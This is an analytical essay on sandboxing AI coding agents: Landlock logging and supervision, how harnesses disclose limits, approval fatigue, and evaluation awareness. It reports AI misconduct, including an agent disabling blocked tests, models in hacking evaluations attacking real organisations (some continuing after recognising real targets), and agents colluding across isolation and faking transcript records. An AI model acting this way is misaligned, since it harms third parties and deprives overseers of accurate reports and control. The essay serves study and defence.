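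A log or a supervisor gives the people responsible for the sandbox more information than the confined process gets. That seems right for a script nobody has read. But this arrangement doesn't help the build tool, which has to make its own decision, unless the harness passes the information on.

### What Landlock logs

Salaün illustrates Landlock's audit records with a shell that may read every file but write only beneath /tmp. The shell tries to write to /etc/passwd, the file that lists user accounts. The main parts of the resulting records are:

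```
domain=1a6fdc679  blockers=fs.write_file  path="/dev/tty"
domain=1a6fdc679  status=allocated  pid=289  exe="/root/sandboxer"
domain=1a6fdc679  blockers=fs.write_file  path="/etc/passwd"
domain=1a6fdc679  status=deallocated  denials=2
```

The domain ID lets an administrator separate this sandbox's refusals from those of others, and the kernel doesn't reuse the ID until the system restarts. The "blockers" field contains the missing right, so the administrator can tell whether EACCES came from Landlock or from the file's permissions. The second record identifies the program that created the domain. The last record gives the total number of refusals, including any that the logging settings excluded.

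Apart from the speculative checks, the log can still miss records because the audit system may silently drop them when its queue is full. Tracepoints, the newer alternative, have no such limit, but an administrator has to switch them on.

The shell in the example was also refused access to /dev/tty, its terminal. Harmless refusals like this can bury a serious one in the log. Linux 7.2 includes an option to quiet them. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, submitted it on 19 June 2026, and an automatic notice from pr-tracker-bot (2026) confirmed the merge the same day. A harness can now mark /dev/tty as quiet for writing. The kernel then still refuses the access but doesn't log it, though tracepoints still report it.

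A hostile package can't use the option to explore unnoticed by adding its own layer that marks every file as quiet. The kernel omits a record only if the innermost layer that refused the access marked the file as quiet, so the package's own layer would have to refuse the access too. The attempt would then fail whatever the outer layers allow, and the package would learn nothing about them.

Reading the audit log or the tracepoints requires elevated privileges because both cover every sandbox on the machine. Salaün says they aren't designed for an ordinary user to monitor a single sandbox. A harness without administrator rights can therefore set up a Landlock domain but can't read in the kernel's log what that domain refused. The developer who wants to know why the tests failed needs another tool or an administrator.

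### A supervisor that can change the rules

A supervisor could receive this information directly. Tingmao Wang (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 0/9] Landlock supervise*, proposed letting an ordinary program control a Landlock sandbox while it runs, for example by asking the user for permission when the confined process needs it. Salaün (2025) called the idea "very promising", and Wang and Salaün later split the work into three stages, beginning with the quiet option. The table shows what existed in October 2026.

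| Feature | Who uses it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Audit records with domain IDs | Administrator | In Linux since 6.15 |
| Quiet option (stage 1) | Whoever writes the policy | In Linux since 7.2 |
| Tracepoints | Administrator | In Linux since 7.3 |
| Domains that a supervisor can change (stage 2) | Harness or other launcher | Proposal of February 2026, with a prototype |
| Notification of refusals (stage 3) | Harness or other launcher | Design options and a prototype |

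The October 2026 edition of Salaün's documentation, which covers Landlock version 12, includes neither of the last two features. Tingmao Wang (2026), in *[RFC] Landlock*, asked for early comments on the design and described the prototype code as largely generated, somewhat buggy and unreviewed.

In this proposal, each supervised layer has a fixed ruleset and a changeable one. The confined process can't alter either, while the supervisor can edit the changeable one at any time. An access has to pass every layer, but within a layer it is enough if one of the two rulesets allows it:

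allowed access = ordinary permissions ∩ (fixed 1 ∪ changeable 1) ∩ (fixed 2 ∪ changeable 2)

For the sales script, the harness could put /usr and the project folder in the fixed ruleset and port 443 in the changeable one. It removes the port when the tests start and can add it back if they need a download. Adding it back has no effect if the tests' launcher has added a second layer that blocks the port.

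The supervisor prepares its changes and then commits them together, and each access check uses either all the old rules or all the new ones. Without this guarantee, an access check could wrongly fail while the supervisor moves a permission from a folder to one of its subfolders. The kernel might check the subfolder before the new rule exists and the parent folder after the old rule is removed.

How the supervisor should withdraw a rule is still open. Under the proposal, the supervisor would call landlock_add_rule, which normally adds rules, with a flag that reduces an existing rule's permissions. Suess (2026), in *[RFC] Landlock*, found it confusing to remove access with a call of that name, and suggested building a complete new ruleset and swapping it in.

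Changeable domains would be of limited use without notification, because the supervisor wouldn't know what the process needs. Tingmao Wang considered extending seccomp's user notification for this purpose. Suess replied that a call's arguments don't always contain the full context, and that reading arguments from the process's memory would bring back the argument race. Suess also considered fanotify, an existing Linux interface for reporting file events, but preferred a dedicated interface because fanotify's blocking notifications currently require an administrator right and Landlock covers ports and signals as well as files.

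The supervisor also couldn't always approve an access directly, because Linux can't pause a process in the middle of some checks, such as the one for creating a file. In those cases the supervisor would have to add a rule that permits the access, which is one reason the plan puts changeable domains before notification.

A process that waits for a supervisor might wait forever. A process that supervised itself might get stuck on a refusal that only it could resolve. Tingmao Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/9] Landlock supervise* wants to forbid self-supervision and expects few other deadlocks, because a supervisor controls only its descendants. Suess pointed out that the ban would be hard to enforce by checking parent-child relationships, since one process can pass its ruleset descriptors to another. Another security module could also block the supervisor until one of its confined children replies.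 Somebody might then have to kill the supervisor, which would refuse the child's request and unblock the child.

A confined process can also try to influence the person who decides whether to grant it permission. Tingmao Wang's (2025) sample program for the first proposal holds back the process's output while a permission request is on the terminal, because the process could otherwise print over the request and trick the user into approving something else.

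### How long an answer stays true

In current kernels, a Landlock domain doesn't change after the kernel has built it, as Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v2 01/17] landlock*, wrote in April. If the sales script could query its own rules today, a refusal would hold until the script exited, provided the file wasn't moved. A permission would normally hold too, unless the script added another Landlock layer. The script could therefore query once at the start and remember the result.

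With a changeable domain, neither result lasts:

| Step | What happens | Connections to port 443 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The script asks about the port and learns that the policy allows it | Allowed |
| 2 | The script starts the tests, and the supervisor removes the port | Refused |
| 3 | A library in the script tries to download data, fails and remembers that it is offline | Refused |
| 4 | The developer approves the download, and the supervisor restores the port | Allowed |
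| 5 | The library doesn't try again | Allowed, but unused |

The permission from step 1 was out of date before the library relied on it, and the library then relied on an outdated refusal. This can happen even without the Landlock proposal, because Sandlock can already withdraw network access when a test runner starts. Asking again before each operation leaves less time for the rules to change, but the supervisor can still change them between the query and the operation.

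Opening a file is more dependable than checking whether access is allowed. Landlock doesn't revoke access to files that are already open, so a script that opened its output file at the start can keep writing to it after the supervisor has removed the rule. A program that needs to be sure of a file before doing something irreversible should therefore open it first. For some other operations, such as shortening an open file, Tingmao Wang did not settle whether to apply the rules in force when the file was opened or those in force when the process makes the change.

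Changes to the rules cause less trouble for diagnosis. A developer who wants to know why a download failed at 14:02 needs the rules that applied then, and later changes don't make that information wrong. But a domain ID in the log currently stands for one fixed policy. If a supervisor could change the policy, the same ID would cover different rules at different times, so the log would also have to show which rules applied at each refusal.

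## What should a coding agent be told about its sandbox?

A coding agent can be told its limits without a new kernel interface, because the model usually runs outside the sandbox. The harness that starts the sales script also sets the script's sandbox policy, so it can add a line such as "commands have no network access" to the model's context. The Python process and the packages that pip installs still have no interface for querying their restrictions.

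Salaün's advice to try an operation and fall back on something else also works differently for an agent, because the model writes the fallback after the attempt fails, whereas a developer writes an ordinary program's fallback in advance. Every failed attempt adds another round of generating a command and reading its output, and describing the limits to the model can avoid some of those rounds. The description could also help an attacker whose instructions the model is following, because the model would know which routes are worth trying, but the vendors already publish their default limits.

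### What three products enforce

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the defaults, as of May 2026, for Codex, the company's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name). Anthropic describes the defaults for Claude Code. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) covers Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the table, the workspace is the folder where the developer starts the agent, and WSL is a part of Windows that runs Linux programs.

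| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| On Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap | Landlock and seccomp |
| On Windows | Its own Windows sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL | The Linux one in WSL | The Linux one in WSL |
| Where commands may write | Workspace and temporary folders | Workspace | Workspace, with exceptions |
| Network | Off | Off | Off |
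| When the sandbox is active | By default | After the user turns it on | In a third of requests |

The rules for reading are much looser. OpenAI lets Codex read files almost anywhere, and Claude Code's sandbox allows reads too. The sales script could therefore open the SSH key under either product, and only the network block would keep the key on the machine. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code has no file restrictions until someone configures them. Cursor's sandbox blocks reads of private files that users list in .cursorignore. On Linux, Cursor has to find each of these files and put a locked copy in its place, which Haugland calls the slowest part of the Linux sandbox.

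Codex and Cursor also protect some files inside the workspace. Git, for example, runs programs called hooks when a developer commits a change. If the sales script could write a hook, its code would run later with all the developer's permissions. Cursor blocks changes to git's hooks and configuration, whereas Codex makes the whole .git folder read-only, so even an ordinary commit needs an exception.

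These products are more restrictive than many others. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code but not Cursor. At one extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, limits only the cost and the number of steps. At the other, Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests, and an operating system sandbox on three platforms.

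Barbaste and colleagues also compared eight of the harnesses with their versions from a quarter earlier and found that developers were moving rules about the agent's behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration. This makes sense for a sandbox, because a setting can block a connection that the model might open despite an instruction to stay offline. The harness can then generate the instruction from the setting, so that the two agree.

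### Where the harness can put the information

| Place | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Codex lists its sandbox modes | The model |
| Description of the shell tool | Cursor states whether commands have file, git and network access | The model |
| Environment variable | Codex marks commands that lack full network access | Every process in the sandbox |
| Result of a failed command | Cursor names the limit that caused the failure | The model |
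| Request for an exception | Codex lets the model ask to run one command outside the sandbox | The model, then the user or a reviewer |

OpenAI's *chore*, a revision of Codex's system prompt, explains each sandbox mode in one line, for example that in read-only mode the model can only read files. The tool description can be more specific. According to *Rust/codex-rs* (2025), its note about commands that need the network appears only if commands can write to the workspace and the network is off.

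The environment variable came from a mistake that Codex made while working on its own code. Two tests start a small local web server, which the Seatbelt policy correctly blocked. *feat: experimental env var* reports that Codex sometimes responded by marking the tests as ignored. If the developer had overlooked one of those edits, that test would have stopped running for everyone on the project. The change therefore makes the harness set CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED for any command without full network access, and the two tests now skip themselves when it is set.

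This variable is close to the yes/no status that Salaün opposed, and ordinary code does change its behaviour in response to it. A test that skips itself this way counts as passed, and Rust's test runner normally hides the output of passing tests, so the summary doesn't show that the test did nothing. But the skip applies only inside the sandbox, whereas an edit to the test would have remained when the code ran elsewhere. A hostile package can also read the variable. Any process can set or clear it for its children, so its value doesn't prove what the real limits are. Codex's own project instructions forbid the model to add or change code that involves the variable, presumably because the model could otherwise use it to skip any test that fails.

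A description of the sandbox can also be false, because the sandbox may not be running as configured. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though an administrator can make this a hard failure. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a similar warning at start-up when Codex lacks the parts it needs on Linux. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agents' sandboxes may fall back silently inside containers. A harness that writes its description from the settings alone could then tell the model that deleting a file outside the workspace will fail, when it would succeed. It would be safer for the harness to try a forbidden operation on a decoy first and describe only the limits that held.

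### One failed installation, three messages

Suppose the sales script needs a charting package and the sandbox has no network. Pip can't look up the registry's address, so it retries a few times and fails. The last line of its output is usually an error about finding no matching version of the package, which suggests a misspelt name.

From this output alone, the model could reasonably infer several causes, most of them wrong. It might correct the name, retry, try another registry, or draw the charts without the package. Developers have seen some of these responses. Haugland reports that Cursor's agent would repeat the same command without asking for more access. In February 2026, a Codex developer asked the agent to build a small Rust program with one dependency. According to the change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's source code, the agent could treat "Could not resolve host"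 as a temporary fault and never ask for network access. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a user writes that the agent instead reported the connection errors and said that it couldn't run the tests.

If the error message shows that the sandbox caused a failure, the model doesn't have to guess the cause. Cursor's harness now adds the limit that caused the failure to the result and sometimes recommends asking for more permissions. When it does, the model will probably ask for them on the next turn. If the message includes the limit but offers no way past it, the model is more likely to look for a package that is already installed.

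A model told the limits beforehand can avoid the failed command. It could request network access first, or plan the charts around the packages already installed. It might also request access unnecessarily, for example before a pip command that would have found the package already installed.

| What the model reads | What it will probably do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A bare connection error | Retry, change something irrelevant, or give up | Developers' and users' reports, without counts |
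| An error that names the sandbox | Request access or choose another method | Cursor's report of better recovery, the rest reasoning |
| The limits, before the first command | Request access early or plan around the limit | Reasoning |

The harness can name the sandbox in an error only if it can identify the cause, and often it can't. It receives the command's text output and exit code, and the same error can come from a sandbox or a broken connection. The error can also change when the sandboxing mechanism does. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock to control files on Linux, but Codex has since moved to bubblewrap. A forbidden write that used to fail with "permission denied" would now normally fail with "read-only file system".

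Codex relies on the model to judge whether the sandbox caused a failure. Since the February change, its instructions have listed failed name lookups and failed downloads as likely effects of the sandbox, and told the model to request an exception when it sees one. The model will sometimes be wrong. If the package registry is down, for example, the user approves a request to run pip outside the sandbox, and pip fails again, now with access to everything. A proxy can report which connections it refused, so the model doesn't have to guess. On macOS, Codex has a test command that logs what the sandbox denied, but the developer has to run it separately.

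### What the developers measured

Cursor and Anthropic both report that sandboxing reduces interruptions. According to Haugland, Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts after it introduced Claude Code's sandbox. Each company measured its own product, and the percentages aren't comparable because Cursor counted stops and Anthropic counted prompts. Cursor's result may also reflect differences between users who run the sandbox and users who don't.

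These numbers mostly measure the effect of having a sandbox rather than the effect of describing it to the model, because a harness can skip the permission prompt when a command can't do much damage. The number of prompts can also fall because an agent gives up when it should ask. The Codex agent that mistook a missing network for a temporary fault and quietly stopped had produced no permission prompt. The February change was meant to make it ask, so a better result would have raised the number of prompts.

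Haugland's other comparison comes closer. Cursor ran its internal benchmark with and without the sandbox, found the repeated commands, and then changed the error messages. Benchmark performance then improved "significantly", but Haugland gives no figure, so we can't tell whether the new messages recovered all of the lost performance or a small part of it. For the Codex change, the developer reran the Rust example and wrote that the agent should now be more likely to ask. One example can confirm that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs.

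To measure the effect of disclosure, a tester would have to keep the model, tasks and sandbox the same and vary only the message. Besides finished tasks, the tester would need to count repeated commands, requests for access and edits that hide a failure. These all matter to the developer, and counting only finished tasks would score the agent that disabled two tests as a success.

There is some indirect evidence about where to describe a sandbox's limits. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program automatically improved a harness. Changes to the tools, the code around them and long-term memory produced the gains, while changes to the system prompt alone did not. The experiment wasn't about sandboxes, but it fits Cursor's experience. Cursor's agent kept repeating blocked commands even though the tool description explained the limits, and it improved after Cursor put the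 explanation in the error message. A model may not connect a long initial prompt with a failed name lookup forty commands later.

Haugland hopes that developers will eventually train models on the limits of their sandbox. Models trained this way might need less explanation, but they could also act as if the same rules applied in a sandbox with different ones.

### What an exception costs

A model that knows it can ask for an exception will ask, and somebody has to answer. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of permission prompts, and the company's testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen fifty prompts. If the sandbox removes 84% of prompts, work that used to produce fifty would produce eight. Users would stay alert for longer, but nearly all of the remaining eight would be requests for something that matters, such as internet access,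 and they would look routine because most software projects install packages.

Jarkko Sakkinen, who is building an agent sandbox that uses the policy format of Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, says he has started to forget that his sandbox is active until it prompts him for a new permission. This experience is ordinary and pleasant, but a user who has forgotten the sandbox isn't well prepared to judge a request to leave it.

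According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Watching can't protect them from a package that sends a secret key to an attacker in the first second of installation.

The damage from a careless approval depends on what the exception covers. In Codex, according to Cunningham, in *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics (#13703)*, a command can use the normal sandbox, request to run outside it, or stay inside with wider permissions for that command alone. OpenAI added the last option in early 2026. Hurd (2026), in *feat(core) Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions (#11871)*, gives the example of writing to one extra folder and planned to add other permissions later. For the sales script's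 installation, the possible exceptions would differ like this:

| Exception | What a malicious package could do during installation |
|---|---|
| Pip runs outside the sandbox | Anything the developer can do |
| Pip stays inside, with full network access | Read most files and send them to any server, but change only the workspace |
| Pip stays inside and can reach only the registry | Read most files, but contact only the registry |

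In all three cases, the user sees nearly the same request to install a package. The model also writes the justification that Codex shows with the request, so if the model is following an attacker's instructions, the attacker has effectively written the justification. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause Claude Code's outer process to run a command outside the sandbox.

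Codex can also offer to remember an approval for all commands that start with the same words. This reduces prompts, but a developer can tell little from those words about what code will run. Codex's instructions to the model give "pytest", the command that runs a Python project's tests, as a good example. A developer who accepts that rule lets all future tests run outside the sandbox without further approval, including any the model has just written.

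A reviewing model can answer approval requests without the fatigue that affects users. In Codex's automatic review, a second model checks for signs such as data leaving the machine or a search for passwords. It rejects critical risks and approves high risks only if the user has clearly authorised the action. An error or timeout in the review also blocks the command. The review is optional, adds to the cost of each session, and covers only actions that need approval. OpenAI uses it for its own developers, together with a network policy that allows expected servers, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones. Under such a policy, installing from the usual registry needs no approval, which probably prevents more fatigue than a better-worded prompt would.

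Another way to avoid requests is to make exceptions impossible. Anthropic did this in the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because users couldn't be expected to judge shell commands. The model's commands and the harness's loop both ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. According to Anthropic, Claude ran there with "no awareness it was sandboxed". The company later moved the loop outside but kept the commands confined, because Cowork had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. With the loop outside, the agent could still respond and help the user find the fault.

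Cowork's boundary shows that a harness can describe limits without offering a way past them. The harness can state that commands have no network access and that nobody can change this during the session. The model then has a reason to plan around the limit and no reason to send requests. Similarly, OpenAI's hosted version of Codex installs the project's packages during a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

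Codex removes the user's secrets after the setup phase, before the agent starts. This protects them from the agent but not from the packages, whose installation code runs while both the secrets and the network are available. Somebody also has to list the packages beforehand. If the agent needs an unlisted charting library halfway through a task, it can't install one, and the most useful thing it can do is report which package the setup phase should have included.

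## Does a model behave differently when it knows it is confined?

When a charting library won't install, a coding agent may conclude that its sandbox has no network. It may also conclude that someone has set up the situation to test it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers test a model to predict how it will act in ordinary use, and the prediction can fail if the model acts differently once it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A model may behave well because it thinks evaluators are watching, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences.

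Small details in a sandbox can reveal that a model is being tested. Downloads fail, the host name is a random string (the default in a Docker container), the home folder holds one project and no trace of earlier work, and the email account has no messages. Evaluators can fix some of these, though making a virtual machine undetectable is impractical. But such details are weak evidence of a test, because the hosted version of Codex also does real work on a fresh machine that is normally offline.

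### Restricted, tested or unreal

A model can believe that it is restricted, that it is being tested, or that nothing in its environment is real. These beliefs are separate, and the model can be right about one and wrong about another.

| Situation | Is the agent restricted? | Is it a test? | Can it do real damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent edits a developer's project with the network off | Yes | No | Yes, to the project |
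| An agent works for an invented company, and another model makes up the results of its commands | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent takes a hacking test on a machine that someone has left connected to the internet by mistake | Less than the evaluators think | Yes | Yes |

A missing network is direct evidence only that the agent is restricted. Concluding that this is a test takes a further inference, and concluding that nothing is real takes another, because a test can involve real people, as a driving test does when there are pedestrians on the road.

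The beliefs also call for different behaviour. An agent that knows it has no network access can plan its work accordingly. An agent that recognises a test should ideally behave as it would otherwise. An agent that thinks nothing is real has lost the main reason not to delete a database or attack a stranger's server.

### How researchers measure recognition

Researchers can search a model's reasoning and output for remarks about being in a test, or show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from one. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect test awareness from the model's internal activity. These methods can disagree because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or identify one when asked without having considered the question while working.

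*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six models with public weights. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, though a probe may partly pick up differences in subject or style. The result doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

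*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the clues models mention as signs of a test. A model may notice a format such as multiple choice, remember a well-known benchmark, or work out from the context that someone is testing a particular ability. According to the title, larger models rely more on context. A sandbox is part of the context, so its details may matter more as models grow. However, this study compared written prompts, such as school maths problems and real chats, and gave the models no machine to explore.

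During training, models can also come to recognize evaluations more often. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

The project mainly studied how to reduce scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. According to OpenAI, covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Both organisations warn that part of the fall may have occurred because the models became better at recognising tests. The researchers also altered the models' reasoning and found that making them aware of the test reduced covert actions, while making them unaware increased them. This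 is good evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour, but little evidence about how a model behaves when it only knows it is restricted.

### Making the environment more realistic

If models recognize tests because the environment looks artificial, they should do so less often in a more realistic one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They started from Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's commands. By default, the testing model can invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they studied the requests that Claude Code sends and built a version of Petri that imitates Claude Code's instructions and tools.

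The researchers also had records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work. A model summarised the tasks in those records, and they reran the tasks in the simulated environment.

| Set of transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | Ordinary work | Real |
| Recreated sessions | Ordinary work | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Mostly AI safety research, with chances to sabotage it | Simulated |

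The staff sessions and the recreated sessions involve the same kinds of task, so a model that can tell them apart is probably reacting to the environment. The researchers showed models one transcript of each kind and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new environment less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons.

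All the models in this comparison still found the sabotage tests more test-like than real work. Since they had mistaken the simulated environment for a real one on ordinary tasks, the sabotage tasks themselves probably raised their suspicion. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because many risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models. They add that the suspicion matters less if the same task would also raise it in real use.

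The researchers also counted how often models brought up the possibility of a test without a prompt to do so:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These rates depend on how one counts. The testing model can rewind a conversation and try again after the model being tested mentions a test, so one test can have several branches. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate rates for the last branch, any branch and the average. On the last branch, every model they compared mentioned a test less often in the new environment than in the original Petri.

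Nobody can tell from this study whether realism changes how often models commit sabotage, because the researchers found no sabotage. They point out that they would have seen the same result from a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reuses the recreated sessions and applies more computation to each simulated step, so that the testing model can revise it after feedback. It also describes two methods that start from real data. In one, called LURE, researchers replay a real agent session and add the test at the end. In the other, a new model continues real conversations from partway through, and its rate of evaluation awareness is close to that in ordinary use.

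None of these studies isolates the sandbox's own features from other clues. Souly and colleagues come closest by separating the environment from the task, but in their simulation another model writes the output of every command, so there is no actual network or host name to vary. An experiment could isolate these features by running the same tasks in a real container and changing one detail at a time, such as the network, host name or account contents. It would also need runs in which the prompt describes the restriction, to separate the effect of being told about it from the effect of discovering it. It is plausible that an empty home folder or a missing network makes a model suspect a test, but for now this is an inference.

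### Models that wrongly believed they were isolated

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

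In all six runs, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests with it. The models therefore started with false information about their restrictions and a false reason to think that nothing they found was real. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the data.

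| Model | Runs | Sign that the systems were real | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It eventually recognised that the target was real | Continued every time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It considered that it might be on the real internet | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | It found that the target had no connection to the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

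Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then dismissed the concern, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that certified its secure connections, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends before people start using the model, so an accurate date can look wrong to it. Its actions affected 15 real systems, and when real automated systems responded, it took the responses for part of the staging.

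The false prompt doesn't fully explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, because that model continued after it had recognised a real target. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operators than to one of the models' alignment. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, and Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it least well. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed. The newest model was the only one that stopped, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

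An incident at AISI in the same month shows that models can do similar things without being falsely told that they are isolated. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, evaluators had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but hadn't told them to avoid other uses of the connection or to leave real people alone. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

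Some of AISI's prompts mistakenly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. This may have pushed it to look elsewhere, but in some runs the agent went outside the scope even when it had the instructions it needed.

OpenAI's July incident is even harder to blame on a false belief about what was real. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from agents taking a hacking test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their instructions clearly allowed them to use only one specified weakness in one target.

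Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but the doubts rarely changed what they did. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and one reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

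OpenAI hadn't set up an automated scorer to read the agents' transcripts and check how they had reached the answer, but the agents believed it had. Despite this belief, at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% successfully faked the record of some commands, in what appeared to be small trials. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warns that those agents made mistakes, so these percentages are approximate.

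### What evaluators should hide or disclose

Evaluators have a reason to hide restrictions that would exist only in the test. The experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports the view that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, and the AISI study shows that models can be less likely to recognise a more realistic test. But these studies don't show that hiding a sandbox's restrictions makes behaviour more representative. Whether hiding them helps depends on the product. If a coding agent will normally be told that its commands have no network access, a test that hides this is less representative than one that includes it.

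A model's setup can greatly affect its behavior. According to OpenAI's report on the July incident, quoted by CyberScoop, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. That drop doesn't measure evaluation awareness, because a harness and system prompt can change a model's instructions and tools as well as its beliefs about whether it is being tested.

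Some direct evidence supports the case against false descriptions. In Anthropic's incidents, the models started from the false statement in the prompt and used it to explain away real systems. Anthropic thinks a prompt that acknowledged the internet access might have changed what Claude did, but it presents this as a possibility, not an experimental result. An outdated description, such as one written before a supervisor restored network access, could do the same harm. This danger is only inferred, since no incident described here happened that way.

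Accurate disclosure could help a cooperative model stay in scope. Anthropic believes that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems it was allowed to attack. The internal research model weakly supports this, because it stopped once it understood what it had reached. The OpenAI agents are evidence against it, since they knew their scope and many ignored it. Accurate information can correct a model's mistake about its situation, but it does much less to restrain an agent that understands the rules and puts the task ahead of them.

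Evaluators can make the instructions safer by writing rules that still apply if the sandbox fails. If the prompt contains only "there is no internet access", the model has no guidance when a connection works. Evaluators could instead list the permitted targets, explain that the environment should be offline, and tell the model to stop and report any connection it finds. They should also test the connection themselves before the run. Such a prompt is untested, and the model would need somewhere to send its report. METR found only three to six cases in which an OpenAI agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some of those agents had noted that they had no way to reach anyone.
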